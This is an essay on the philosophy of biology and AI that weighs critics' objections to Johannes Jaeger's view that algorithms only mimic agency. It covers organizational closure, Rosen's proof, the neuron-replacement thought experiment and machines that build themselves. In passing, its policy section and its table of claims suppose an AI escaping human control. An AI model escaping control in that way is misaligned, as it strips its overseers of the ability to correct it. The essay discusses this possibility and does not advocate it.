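# Criticisms of Johannes Jaeger's case against algorithmic agency and his replies

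## What Jaeger argues

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, argues that artificial intelligence systems imitate agency without having it. An agent, in the everyday sense, has goals and acts to reach them. Software companies now use the word for programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which Jaeger thinks is wrong. He argues that living things, down to the simplest bacterium, can set and pursue goals that arise from their own organization, a capacity he calls natural agency. In his view, a computer program only works towards goals that somebody else supplied. He would replace the name "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", meaning algorithms that imitate intelligent behaviour without the organization behind it.

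Jaeger uses this argument to predict that present methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the breadth of human intelligence). On the same grounds, he advises lawmakers to deal with the AI they already have rather than with machines that might one day run out of control. Few published critics name him. Most criticize the broader group of arguments that tie agency or mind to life.

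In the podcast interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), the host of Brain Inspired introduces Jaeger as associate faculty at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, a freelance researcher and an educator. He is writing two books on the subject, but the case his critics address rests mainly on three papers. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli, Jaeger and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that algorithms cannot achieve AGI because they cannot discover new uses for things. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), published in a journal as a commentary in February 2024, Jaeger argued that organisms and algorithms differ in three ways. The longest and most technical of the three papers is *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), by Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues including the psychologist John Vervaeke, the philosopher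 Denis Walsh and Alex Djedovic. They hold that every organism can pick out what matters in its surroundings, and that no algorithm fully captures how it does so.

### The view he opposes

Functionalism is the view that having a mind or agency depends on how a system's states work together, not on what it is made of. Jaeger mainly argues against computationalism, the version of functionalism that says these states work together by computing. If computationalism is true, the right program running on any adequate machine would have a mind, and nothing in principle would prevent today's software from becoming a real agent.

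In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk from February 2026, Jaeger calls computationalism a metaphysical framework that no experiment could test. When Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation in the 1930s, they were describing how people calculate by rote, following fixed rules. Jaeger thinks later scientists mistook this model of one human activity for a description of the brain, and some of them for a description of the whole physical world. He does not deny that brains compute or that computer models of living things are useful, only that computing is what makes a brain a mind or a cell an agent.

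Jaeger writes that living matter is distinctive because of the way its processes depend on one another, and he allows that minds may exist elsewhere on "utterly alien chemistries". He and the functionalist therefore agree that organization matters. They disagree about whether anyone could separate that organization from its material and run it as a program on something else.

### A bacterium and a language model

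A bacterium and a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue text, can both appear to pursue sugar. In water that is sweeter on one side, the bacterium moves towards the sugar by changing how often its flagella alter their motion. When someone asks the language model to find the cheapest sugar on sale in Vienna, it searches, compares and returns an answer.

Jaeger and colleagues insist that the bacterium has no intentions or awareness. Its response is an evolved habit, and it can misfire, since outside the laboratory there is not always food at the top of the gradient. They count the bacterium as an agent because of how a cell stays in existence, which is also what makes sugar good for it.

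A cell makes itself. Jaeger explains this with a model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, in which three processes hold each other up:

- Metabolism turns nutrients into amino acids and strings them into chains. Enzymes speed these reactions along, and enzymes are proteins, which is to say chains that have already folded into a working shape.
- Folding mostly happens by itself, but only if the cell's interior stays within narrow limits of acidity, salts and other substances.
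- Transport across the membrane keeps the interior within those limits. The transporters that do the work are folded proteins too, and the membrane's fats come from metabolism.

If any one of these stops, the other two stop as well. Biologists call this continual self-production autopoiesis. It is possible because of organizational closure, which means that every process a system needs is enabled by something the system produces. A cell with organizational closure still has to take in sugar, because building and repairing take energy. A candle flame also needs a flow of energy, but it does not make the parts that keep it burning.

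Jaeger derives his account of goals from this. A cell that stops rebuilding itself dies, so some things are good for it and others bad, and its primary goal, which nobody gave it, is to carry on existing. By contrast, engineers chose what to train a language model for, other people assembled the text, a factory made the chips, and a user typed the request. An operator can store the model, delete it, and load it again next year without any loss of performance. Its output benefits the user rather than the model. Jaeger grants that a program can have purposes, a degree of autonomy in selecting among tasks, and even models of the physical world, but he denies that any of those purposes is its own.

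Jaeger and his co-authors acknowledge that the bacterium did not choose its taste for sugar, which came from natural selection. The difference they need between a bacterium and an algorithm therefore has to be that swimming towards sugar helps maintain the bacterium itself, not that the bacterium invented the behaviour.

Jaeger's next difference, which he calls embodiment, concerns how code relates to matter. The theoretical model for nearly all modern computers is the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any procedure written as exact rules. It has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a table of rules that the head follows. Because the rules can themselves be stored on the tape, one machine can run any program. That flexibility depends on hardware-software separation, the design principle that a program does not build or alter the physical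 machine it runs on. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA sequence codes for enzymes, including those that read the DNA, as if a tape produced its own reading head. The sequence also doesn't specify everything, because protein folding depends on the state of the whole cell.

Jaeger argues that putting the program in a robot would not make it an agent. A language model could steer a robot that walks to the shop and carries sugar home, but designers would have supplied the robot's sensors and motors and the rules that translate between them and the code, whereas a bacterium grows its own equivalents of all these.

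The last difference between organisms and algorithms is the kind of world each inhabits. Jaeger borrows a distinction from the statistician L. J. Savage. In a small world every problem is already well defined, while in a large world most problems are not. In the interview with Brain Inspired, Jaeger uses chess as his example of a small world, because the legal moves are clear in any position even though the number of possible games is astronomical. A bacterium has no such defined set of moves, and the signals that reach it are scarce, ambiguous or misleading. Sometimes sugar and poison lie in the same direction.

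A problem has to be defined before any rule for solving it can apply, and defining it requires deciding what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can solve this problem of relevance in general, because the attempt leads to a regress. They reason that a program needs a defined space in which to search for the relevant features of a situation, but setting the limits of that space also requires deciding what is relevant, which needs another search space. They say organisms avoid this regress because relevance depends on goals, and organisms have goals.

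Roli and colleagues use the example of an engine block, which can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut. No one can list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. A planning program will find that the block can crack a coconut only if its programmers have already told it, in effect, that hard corners break breakable things. Roli and colleagues anticipate the reply that machine learning finds patterns nobody listed. They answer that designers still choose the variables and the measure of success, so the program's world is implicitly predefined. This is a very broad use of "implicitly". The training text of a model trained on a large share of what people have written includes many descriptions of hard corners and coconuts. If all of that counts as predefined, the limit may be real but seldom show in practice.

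### From agency to policy

To get from bacteria to AGI, Jaeger needs a definition of general intelligence. He takes a list of seven marks from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat:

- reasoning, especially drawing inferences;
- solving problems;
- learning;
- drawing on common sense;
- setting one's own goals and revising them;
- coping with ambiguity and with situations where the problem itself is unclear;
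- finding new ways to represent what one has learned.

Jaeger thinks that only reasoning, problem solving and learning can be properly formalized, and learning only to the extent that explicit statements can express it. He concedes that algorithms outdo people at chess, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs, so their success at these tasks is not evidence against him. But he also says that they cannot compete with people in situations that require common sense or involve misleading information. This is a claim about performance, so tests could refute it.

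Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system has natural agency only if it can set goals that arise from its own organization.
2. Such goals arise only in a system that must work to keep producing itself, because only for such a system is anything good or bad.
3. Self-production requires organizational closure, which a machine built on hardware-software separation cannot have.
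4. Present AI runs on machines of exactly that design, and people supply the hardware, the data and the objectives.

*First conclusion: current AI has no natural agency.*

5. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so AGI is not in prospect within the present framework.
6. An AI that ran free of human control in pursuit of its own ends would have to be an AGI of this sort.
7. Narrow AI, by contrast, is already in use, and some of its uses are dangerous or deceptive.

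*Second conclusion: policy should attend to present narrow AI, not to runaway AGI.*

Few people will dispute that humans build the chips and choose the training objectives. Jaeger's argument depends mainly on the tie between goals and self-production, and critics accuse him of settling the issue by definition. He also gives little argument for the assumption that only a system with goals of its own could escape control. He does support regulation of industry, which he calls "urgent and indispensable", and he wants the law to ensure that people can always tell an algorithm from a real agent.

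### How strong is the claim?

The strength of Jaeger's claim varies between texts, and sometimes within one. The abstract of the mimicry paper calls true AGI "extremely unlikely" in the current algorithmic framework. A few pages later, Jaeger writes that no purely algorithmic system is capable of true embodied agency, even inside a robot, and that language models will never set their own goals. These claims are hard to reconcile. If general intelligence requires setting one's own goals and no algorithm can do so, then the chance of AGI from algorithms alone is zero, and "unlikely" is too weak. Two years before the journal version, Roli and colleagues had stated more bluntly that AGI is impossible in the current algorithmic frame, even for robots.

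The hedge makes more sense as a prediction about whether engineers will leave that frame. Jaeger says they would need an architecture that gives rise to intrinsic goals, a way of computing that doesn't separate hardware from software, and materials far more flexible than those now available. He doubts that anyone will manage this soon, if at all. If AGI ever arrives, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues also leave room for robots made from living cells.

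By 2026, Jaeger uses stronger language about existing machines. He denies that it is an open empirical question whether current computing architectures can support selfhood or sentience: "They cannot, by design." He relies partly on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computation completely captures a living system. Jaeger is more cautious about materials in the same essay, saying only that today's metal- and silicate-based technology is "very probably" unsuitable.

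An objection can therefore apply to one of these claims without applying to the others. Hardware that built and repaired itself would undermine the forecast, but Jaeger could still say that no algorithm by itself is an agent. A language model that coped well with ill-defined problems would count against his account of what algorithms can do, but he could still deny that it had any goals of its own. He also told Brain Inspired that people will probably build sentient machines at some point, but that by then the machines would be living systems and, like a cat, would not necessarily do what anyone wanted.

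## Is the conclusion built into the definitions?

If "agency" means having goals that come from producing oneself, and a "machine" is something that does not produce itself, then no machine is an agent, and we can conclude this without examining one. Jaeger gives readers reason to suspect that he argues this way. In the mimicry paper, he writes that algorithms are "by definition" purely syntactic, that language models are "by definition" programmed for a specific task, and that an algorithm "by definition" exists in a closed world.

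Jaeger also defines "machine" in two ways. In the mimicry paper, he describes machines as mechanisms "which have a purpose imposed on them by an external agent". This definition alone rules out machine agency, since a purpose imposed from outside is not the machine's own. In *The Cyborg Myth*, he calls a machine any physical system whose functions a universal Turing machine can simulate perfectly, regardless of who made it or why. A moon in orbit might be a machine in this later sense, if its motion is computable, but not in the earlier one, because nobody gave it a purpose.

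Jaeger's later definition leads to his conclusion only if he adds Rosen's claim that no Turing machine can perfectly simulate a system that produces itself. That claim could be false, so the argument does not rest entirely on definitions. But no engineer could build a counterexample to "no machine is an agent", because if a device began to build itself and pursue its own goals, Jaeger would say that it had become a living system and was no longer a machine.

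His main claims differ a good deal in how far evidence could touch them:

| Claim | True by definition? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A natural agent's goals arise from its own organization | Yes | Nothing, though one may prefer another definition |
| Only a system that must work to keep existing has goals of its own | No, though Jaeger often writes as if it were | A convincing case of something that has its own goals and does not maintain itself |
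| Software that cannot alter its hardware does not build its hardware | Yes | Nothing |
| Today's AI runs on such hardware, and people build it | No | Inspecting the machines, which at present bears him out |
| General intelligence includes setting one's own goals | Yes, on the list he takes from Roitblat | Nothing, though another list could leave it out |
| No computation completely captures a living system | No | An error in Rosen's mathematics |
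| Algorithms cannot compete with people where a task needs common sense | No | Test results |
| Only an AI with goals of its own could escape control | No | An AI that escaped while pursuing a goal someone gave it |

The case against artificial agency depends mostly on the second row. A critic can agree that a bacterium has a stake in its own survival and still ask why having a goal requires such a stake.

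### Levin on machines and hybrids

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, attacks the slogan "living things are not machines" in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, a March 2025 essay in Noema. He does not name Jaeger, but he mentions Jaeger's co-authors Kauffman and Roli among the people whose work on the question he finds thoughtful. He is more critical of writers who never say whether "machine" means twentieth-century machines, today's machines, or anything engineers might ever make.

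This complaint mostly doesn't apply to Jaeger, who has defined the word and usually limits his claims to present computer architecture. Levin says that some defenders of the slogan, when pressed, claim only that the machines built so far are nothing like life. Levin largely agrees with that claim but expects it to become outdated quickly. Jaeger expects it to hold for a long time, so on this point they disagree more about the future of engineering than about definitions.

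Levin raises a harder problem when he asks whether a being made of half human cells and half engineered circuitry would be a machine or alive. Jaeger has part of an answer, since he accepts that organisms contain mechanisms and that an artificial leg does not turn its owner into somebody else. He could ask whether a hybrid, as a whole, still produces what it needs. But on a strict reading, a patient who depends on a pacemaker lacks organizational closure, because a factory made the part that keeps the heart beating. Jaeger could relax the requirement so that a system need only enable most of its own processes. Closure would then come in degrees, and presumably agency would too, which is close to Levin's position. Or he could say that each of the patient's cells still has closure, but that would make the cells agents and leave the patient's own status unexplained.

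Levin thinks that words like "machine" and "agent" are proposals about how to deal with a system. He places a clock, a thermostat, a dog and a person along a continuum. One rewires or adjusts the clock, resets the thermostat's goal, trains the dog and reasons with the person. Experiments show which tools work on which system, and more than one set may work on the same system. Treating a body as a mechanical device works well for an orthopedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. On this view, a program's following an algorithm does not rule out a mind, just as a brain's obeying the laws of chemistry does not.

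This is a sensible rule for laboratories, but it doesn't answer Jaeger's question of whose goals a system pursues. Levin says that such terms are as much about the user's intentions as about the system. People train both dogs and language models, and the success of the training doesn't show whether either has anything to gain or lose.

Jaeger has publicly and impolitely answered Levin in a blog post entitled "Why TAME is lame", which refers to Levin's "Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere". According to Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), Jaeger complains that Levin exaggerates the role of bioelectric fields in development and evolution, and that Levin's laboratory work presupposes a particular metaphysics. The Footnotes2Plato blogger, a process philosopher who has interviewed Levin, disagrees on the second point. He thinks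 Levin attributes minds to things only where doing so helps to predict experimental results.

In a podcast interview with Matthew Sheffield, published as *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Jaeger says that Levin's framework led him to the idea that sorting algorithms think and have experiences. Jaeger argues that such an absurd conclusion should have made Levin question his assumptions. The Noema essay makes the milder claim that even simple algorithms have competencies nobody expected. Calling a conclusion absurd also refutes it only for people who already agree with him about which things can have minds.

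### What would change a sceptic's mind?

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, explicitly accuses AI sceptics of winning by definition. His main target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who grants AI a kind of agency but denies it intelligence. Gilestro describes a trap that begins with the conviction that some kind of being cannot have a certain ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic redescribes it as imitation to preserve the conviction.

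Gilestro, who works on insects, gives the example of an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar. When their turn came, they rolled whichever ball was closer rather than simply copying what they had seen, but sceptics still called the behaviour a reflex.

To separate this habit from reasonable doubt, he proposes what he calls the concession test. He asks the sceptic to suppose that language models keep improving as they have for the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar problems, and to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. The sceptic must name a test that someone could in principle run and that would also count as evidence for a human or an animal, and must commit to it before the results come in.

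Jaeger has not replied to Gilestro in his main papers, but his position implies an answer. To decide whether something is an agent, he would look for autopoiesis. A biologist could check for it, Jaeger applies the same standard to bacteria, and the idea is decades older than language models, so he meets the three conditions rather well. But no improvement in a model's abilities would count toward agency, because he says agency is not a matter of size or scale. He told Sheffield that language models will never think as long as they remain software running on present hardware. Gilestro would say that this conclusion is fixed by what a model is, and he treats that alone as enough to diagnose the trap.

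That seems too severe for agency and about right for intelligence. Jaeger borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison between counterfeit people and counterfeit money. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on where it came from. But a copied key that opens the door is a real key. If having one's own goals depends on how a system came to have them and what they do for it, then agency is more like the banknote, and Jaeger is entitled to consider more than behaviour. Solving problems is more like the key. Jaeger himself accepts that algorithms outdo people at long mathematical proofs, and a valid proof is a real proof whatever produced it.

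Gilestro writes that one may accept a system's problem-solving ability and still legitimately doubt that it has autonomous agency. In his account, a base model, which has only learned to continue text, has no goals of its own. Later training and users' prompts impose goal-like behaviour on a chatbot, and a model with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals autonomously. Jaeger could accept much of this description. Gilestro's paper therefore gives good reason to drop the name "algorithmic mimicry", but much weaker reason to conclude that language models are agents.

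### Rival definitions of an agent

Some philosophers define agency so that a program can have it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining what something does by its beliefs and desires. List treats a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. He holds that we have reason to regard a system as an agent if explanations in these terms work well. He thinks they already do for many AI systems, and that describing only the low-level algorithms would miss what those systems can do.

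Dennett counts anything predictable in this way as an intentional system. List also offers a more cautious reading, in which a good explanation is evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. List does not discuss Jaeger, but he cites a similar 2017 argument that present robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes" (things whose parts exist by means of one another). He classes it among accounts that require more than his own.

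If a desire is just a representation of a target state, a chess program has one, and List's definition leads to "yes" almost as easily as Jaeger's leads to "no". List's definition is somewhat more open to testing against evidence, because a system could behave in ways that no set of beliefs and desires would explain. But it does not address whether the target belongs to the program or its programmer.

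Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, though they insist they are not functionalists. They object to the step from "this is an X" to "this is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, for example, but it doesn't follow that he is just that. If a sceptic replies that text prediction explains everything a model does, Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding a question. If it does, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands, and if it doesn't, he has assumed what he set out to show.

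Jaeger comes close to building his conclusion into his definitions when he says that a language model only reproduces patterns and that all the meaning comes from the people who build and use it. His argument about agency is stronger, because he names what he thinks is missing and explains why it matters.

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne instead question the agency of organisms. In *Biological agency* (2025) they argue that biology does not need the idea that all organisms are agents, and that current evidence does not support it. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine in *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that organisms have goals because natural selection adapted them to achieve certain things. In his view, the further claim that organisms devise these goals themselves explains nothing and can be tested only in creatures able to report on their own minds. He and Gawne also think it is circular to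 define agency as the capacity to act in ways that serve one's goals and then explain an organism's behaviour by its agency. If they are right, Jaeger's contrast between organisms and algorithms fails, because a bacterium is no more an agent than a program is.

Their critique covers work by Sonia Sultan, a biologist who has written on agency with Denis Walsh, one of Jaeger's co-authors on the relevance paper. Sultan answers that biological agency involves no conscious desire and can be tested. She and her colleagues use the term for an organism's capacity to help sustain itself by regulating its structure and activities as conditions change. The science writer Philip Ball takes her side in *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, citing Jaeger among others. He thinks it is at least conceivable that biologists could make agency measurable. Jaeger needs more than that if natural agency is to explain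 things as well as classify them.

### Jaeger's defence of his terms

Jaeger answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that his words mark a real difference in organization. Anyone can verify that a cell, unlike a computer, makes the parts that keep it going. In the mimicry paper, he acknowledges that "agent" means different things in different disciplines and says he is using the biological sense. As support, he quotes the Encyclopaedia Britannica, which defines a software agent as a program that acts "on behalf of an individual or an organization".

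This is a fair defence of drawing the line, but it doesn't show that having goals depends on which side of the line a thing is on. Similarly, suckling young is a real difference between whales and fish, but it doesn't determine which of them can swim.

In 2022, Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who had written a paper on relevance with Vervaeke in 2012, argued that the dispute over whether brains are computers is semantic, because the answer depends on how "computer" is defined. The same could be said of much of the dispute about "agent". It would not apply to Jaeger's predictions about what AI will fail to do, which are true or false however "agent" is defined.

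Jaeger also told Sheffield that people accuse him of metaphysics whenever he looks behind a machine's behaviour, but that the belief that minds are machines is itself an unproved metaphysical assumption. He traces this belief to Descartes in the seventeenth century, when the most impressive machines were clocks, and thinks people now make the same mistake with computers. He may be right about the history, but showing that the opposing assumption is unproved does not prove his own. Several of his critics also don't assume that minds are machines. Levin says that computationalism cannot fully account for living things, and Cappelen and Dever reject functionalism altogether.

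### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The argument for computationalism that Jaeger examines most closely is a thought experiment. He attributes it to the computer scientist Hans Moravec, in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, and to the philosopher David Chalmers, in a 1995 paper called *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. It goes like this:

1. Engineers make an electronic device that does everything one particular neuron does.
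2. Surgeons swap the neuron for the device. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves as before.
3. They repeat this until no neurons remain.
4. At no single swap does it seem plausible that the mind disappeared.
5. The mind therefore depends on what the parts do, not on what they are made of.

Jaeger compares this to the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. He accepts the reasoning for ships, because a plank has a fixed shape and a known function, and the crew can replace it in dry dock. But "Cells are not planks", he writes, and he raises two objections.

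The first is that nobody can list everything a neuron does. In the argument, a neuron contributes to the mind only by sending electrical impulses along fixed connections. Real neurons also grow, maintain themselves, respond to hormones and to neighbouring cells of other types, and change their signalling rates depending on their history. Because the list has no end, engineers could never know that a device had captured every function that matters. Assuming that it had means assuming that the mind is an abstract pattern, which the argument was meant to show.

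This is a strong objection to anyone who offers the thought experiment as evidence that brain uploading will work, but it is weaker against Chalmers, who stipulates that the replacement has the same function and asks what would follow. He reasons that if qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks) faded as the devices went in, the person would still sincerely insist that colours were as bright as ever, and would be badly wrong about their own experience while thinking normally. He finds that hard to believe. To reject his stipulation outright, Jaeger has to show that no device could match a neuron even in principle, and for that he again depends on Rosen. The practical difficulty isn't enough, because people lose neurons throughout life without losing their minds, so a replacement might not have to be perfect.

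Jaeger's other objection is that the neuron swaps are discrete. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, each swap takes time, and a living body cannot shut down during the work. He is right that the mind could, logically, vanish at one particular swap, but the thought experiment already proceeds in discrete steps. It relies on how unlikely it seems that a single neuron among billions could make the difference, and Jaeger gives no reason to think it likely.

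Chalmers's argument is about consciousness, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't prove that the person with the electronic brain is an agent in Jaeger's sense. But it can be adapted to test Jaeger's claim that only self-producing systems have their own goals. Suppose a woman intends to visit her daughter on Friday, and by Thursday engineers have replaced every cell in her body, as in the version of the story that Jaeger ascribes to Moravec. She still talks about the visit and buys a train ticket. Her new body doesn't produce itself, so on Jaeger's account the plan is no longer her own goal. Most people would find that very hard to accept. Jaeger avoids saying it by denying that such a replacement is possible, so he has not had to apply his definition to this case.

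Two of Jaeger's claims are also inconsistent as they stand. Early in *The Cyborg Myth*, he says that computationalism rests on assumptions that no experiment could test, "even in principle". But on whether the mind would survive the swaps, he writes that "we'd have to do the experiment to find out", and he challenges his opponents: "Do the swaps!" On the most charitable reading, the swaps would test only whether a device can take over a neuron's work without changing what the person does. They would not show whether experience had survived, because the person would report the same thing either way.

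On that reading, though, his opponents could make every swap successfully and still not show what he asks them to show. And if no experiment could establish that minds are separable from their material, none could establish that they are inseparable from it either. Jaeger calls the claim that they are separable dogma. He holds that they are inseparable, a view he calls biological naturalism, and describes it as "by far our best explanation" of why organisms and machines can do different things, though he says it needs more empirical support.

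## Could a machine maintain and build itself?

Even if Jaeger is right that only a system that produces itself can have its own goals, engineers might try to build such a system. They could simulate one in software, connect software to robots and networks, or make hardware that manufactures and repairs its own parts. Jaeger has replied to all three proposals. Most of the technical criticism targets Robert Rosen, whose mathematics Jaeger relies on, and predates Jaeger's papers on AI.

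### Rosen's proof

Rosen distinguished the material that a process transforms from whatever does the transforming, which Jaeger calls the processor. In a cell, nutrients are material and enzymes are processors. Rosen's model of an organism has three processors, and each of them makes another:

- Metabolism, *f*, turns nutrients, *A*, into products, *B*.
- Repair, *Φ*, turns *B* into new *f*.
- Replication is the work of *B* itself, which now acts as a processor and turns *f* into new *Φ*.

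In symbols, *f*(*A*) = *B*, *Φ*(*B*) = *f* and *B*(*f*) = *Φ*. The nutrients come from outside, but the processors don't, so this is a mathematical version of organizational closure. In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen argued that no machine could have such a structure. In 2006 two computer scientists, Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstructed his proof, which uses a variant of the model where *f* does two jobs: it makes *B* from *A*, and it also makes *Φ* from *B*. The proof runs roughly like this:

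1. Suppose the system is a machine. Then a list of the states of its parts describes it completely, and each job belongs to a particular part.
2. Since *f* does two jobs, it must consist of two parts.
3. *Φ* now has two parts to rebuild, which are two jobs, so it must consist of two parts as well.
4. Something has to rebuild both parts of *Φ*, which requires another split, and so on.
5. However far this goes, some part is left that nothing in the system maintains. The system is therefore not closed, which contradicts the assumption.

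Chu and Ho reject the idea that each job in a machine belongs to a particular part. They imagine a computer simulated on a grid of cells, as in Conway's Game of Life, next to an identical but blank grid. A cell in the first grid helps to run the computer, but it would do nothing if the computer ran on the second grid instead. A cell's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the system, even in a machine. If jobs in machines don't belong to particular parts either, Rosen has not found a difference between machines and organisms.

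This objection also applies to Jaeger, who writes in the mimicry paper that one can generally trace a machine's functions to particular physical parts. He told Brain Inspired that Rosen's diagram didn't fit a real cell, and that Hofmeyr has since replaced it with one that does and keeps all the original's characteristics. But a more accurate diagram of the cell doesn't answer this objection, which is about machines.

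### Three programs that write one another

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, tried to write Rosen's circle as a program. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language from the 1930s that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. In it, the same expression can serve as a function, an input or a result, as Rosen's three processors must.

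Substituting Rosen's equations into one another gives *f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*), where writing two expressions side by side means applying the first to the second. This defines *f* in terms of itself. If *G* is the operation on the right-hand side, a solution is any *f* for which *G*(*f*) = *f*. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, *Y*, which produces such an expression for any *G*. So *f* = *YG*, and *B* and *Φ* follow from it. The result is a program that produces a second program, which produces a third, which produces the first. Mossio and colleagues call this quite ordinary in functional programming. They claim only that a computable solution exists, not that it resembles a real metabolism.

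They also discuss the word "impredicative", on which Jaeger and his co-authors rest much of their case. A definition is impredicative if it refers to a collection that includes the thing being defined. Jaeger's example is "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by comparing it with a group it belongs to. He says protein folding and the cell's interior are impredicative together, because each exists only through the other. All the cell's processes have to be running for any of them to run, and he concludes that nobody can list all the states such a system might reach. Jaeger and colleagues also say that picking out what matters is not algorithmic, because it is impredicative.

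Mossio and colleagues, responding to earlier authors, make two points against this inference. First, Rosen's equations are circular but not impredicative in the mathematical sense, because their terms refer to one another and not to a collection that contains them. Second, some impredicative systems are computable, including System F, which helped computer scientists design programming languages. Jaeger's own example is also computable, since a very short program can find the biggest fish in a list of fish.

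Rosen's defenders have called Chu and Ho's criticism wrong and irrelevant. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) regard Rosen's claim that an organism must make its own catalysts as uncontroversial. But they say his further conclusion, that organisms cannot be simulated, has led to much argument, most of it mathematical and hard to follow.

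### What a simulation leaves out

Jaeger concedes that programs can generate self-producing dynamics, and he cites the paper by Mossio and colleagues as an example. He denies only that such a simulation could be complete. He reads Rosen as claiming that no simulation will capture everything a cell might do in the future, not that simulating a cell is impossible. Jaeger compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

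This more modest claim is easier to believe, but it supports his case less. He said on Brain Inspired that no model is perfect, which is also true of models of rivers and candle flames. To separate organisms from everything else, he needs to show that models of organisms are incomplete for a special reason. The reason he offers is the circularity that Mossio and colleagues programmed. A gap in a simulation also doesn't show whether the missing part has anything to do with goals.

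Jaeger also replies that programs which rewrite one another still follow a fixed rule that somebody imposed, which in the lambda calculus is the rule for substituting one expression into another. But a cell can't alter the laws of chemistry either. Jaeger insists that organisms obey the laws of physics, so when he says that a cell regenerates its own rules, he must mean something like which enzymes are present and what they do. The three programs also make rules of this kind for each other.

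Jaeger's argument is stronger when he turns to the computer itself. If its power supply burns out, all three programs stop, and nothing they write can replace it. Mossio and colleagues agree that no computer produces its own reading head by running a program, and that in this sense a computer can simulate closure but not have it. One could object that the computer is to the simulated cell what physics is to a real one, but unlike physics, a computer wears out and needs someone to repair it.

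A simulated cell therefore fails Jaeger's test for natural agency, whether or not Rosen's argument holds. Jaeger's stronger claim, that organisms can do things no algorithm will ever do, relies on Rosen, and the published proof is too doubtful to support it. Chu and Ho (2007) gave a fair assessment in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* when they wrote that there was no convincing example of life in a computer and no hard argument against it.

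### Robots and networks

Another objection is that Jaeger has an outdated picture of computing. Turing's machine reads its input, calculates and stops, whereas modern computers exchange messages continually and control machines that move in an unpredictable world. Jaeger says his critics "may have a point" and revises his picture to a network of many universal Turing machines, each feeding its output to others. The machines never have to halt, they run at varying speeds, and some of their steps may be random, so nobody can predict exactly what the network will do.

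He then argues that this changes nothing essential. None of the machines can alter its own hardware, and they can communicate only because people have agreed on technical standards, as they did for the internet. He takes the same view of robots, because designers still supply their sensors and motors.

This accurately describes present robots, but it's not clear why it should matter who supplied a sensor. A deaf person with a cochlear implant hears through a device that engineers designed, using rules they wrote, and she doesn't lose her own goals when she switches it on. She didn't invent the language she hears, either. Jaeger would presumably say that she is an agent because the rest of her body produces itself. If so, the robot is disqualified because nothing in it maintains the whole, and a manufactured camera wouldn't disqualify a robot that maintained itself.

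### The factory and the regress

The natural next step is to let the software run the factory that makes its hardware. Jaeger says this leads to an infinite regress, because something has to make the factory's machines, and something else has to make the machines that make them. In his view, the regress can stop only when somebody outside the system supplies a ready-made machine.

This would follow only if machines could not make one another, so that every machine had to come from a new kind of machine. But an automated plant could have three departments that make one another's parts. The workshop makes pumps, filters and robot arms. The ventilation system uses the pumps and filters to keep the air free of dust. In the clean air, the third department makes the chips that control the workshop, the ventilation and its own equipment. Robot arms replace whatever wears out. This is the same kind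 of circle as in Hofmeyr's cell, including an internal environment that every department depends on and no single machine provides. The plant would need ore and electricity from outside, just as a cell needs sugar.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that builds itself in the middle of the twentieth century. Chu and Ho describe its central part, the universal constructor, which can build any machine if it has enough supplies and a description of what to build. A control unit puts the steps in order. Such a machine seems to need a description that includes a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. The constructor first follows it as instructions, and then a copier duplicates it without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. Cells use DNA in both ways.

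The best-known version of von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton shows that self-construction need not involve an infinite regress. But it exists only on an abstract grid, where parts never wear out and supplies appear as needed, so it doesn't show that anyone could build a physical one. Jaeger himself describes the organization of a cell as basically a version of von Neumann's automaton that is compatible with the laws of physics.

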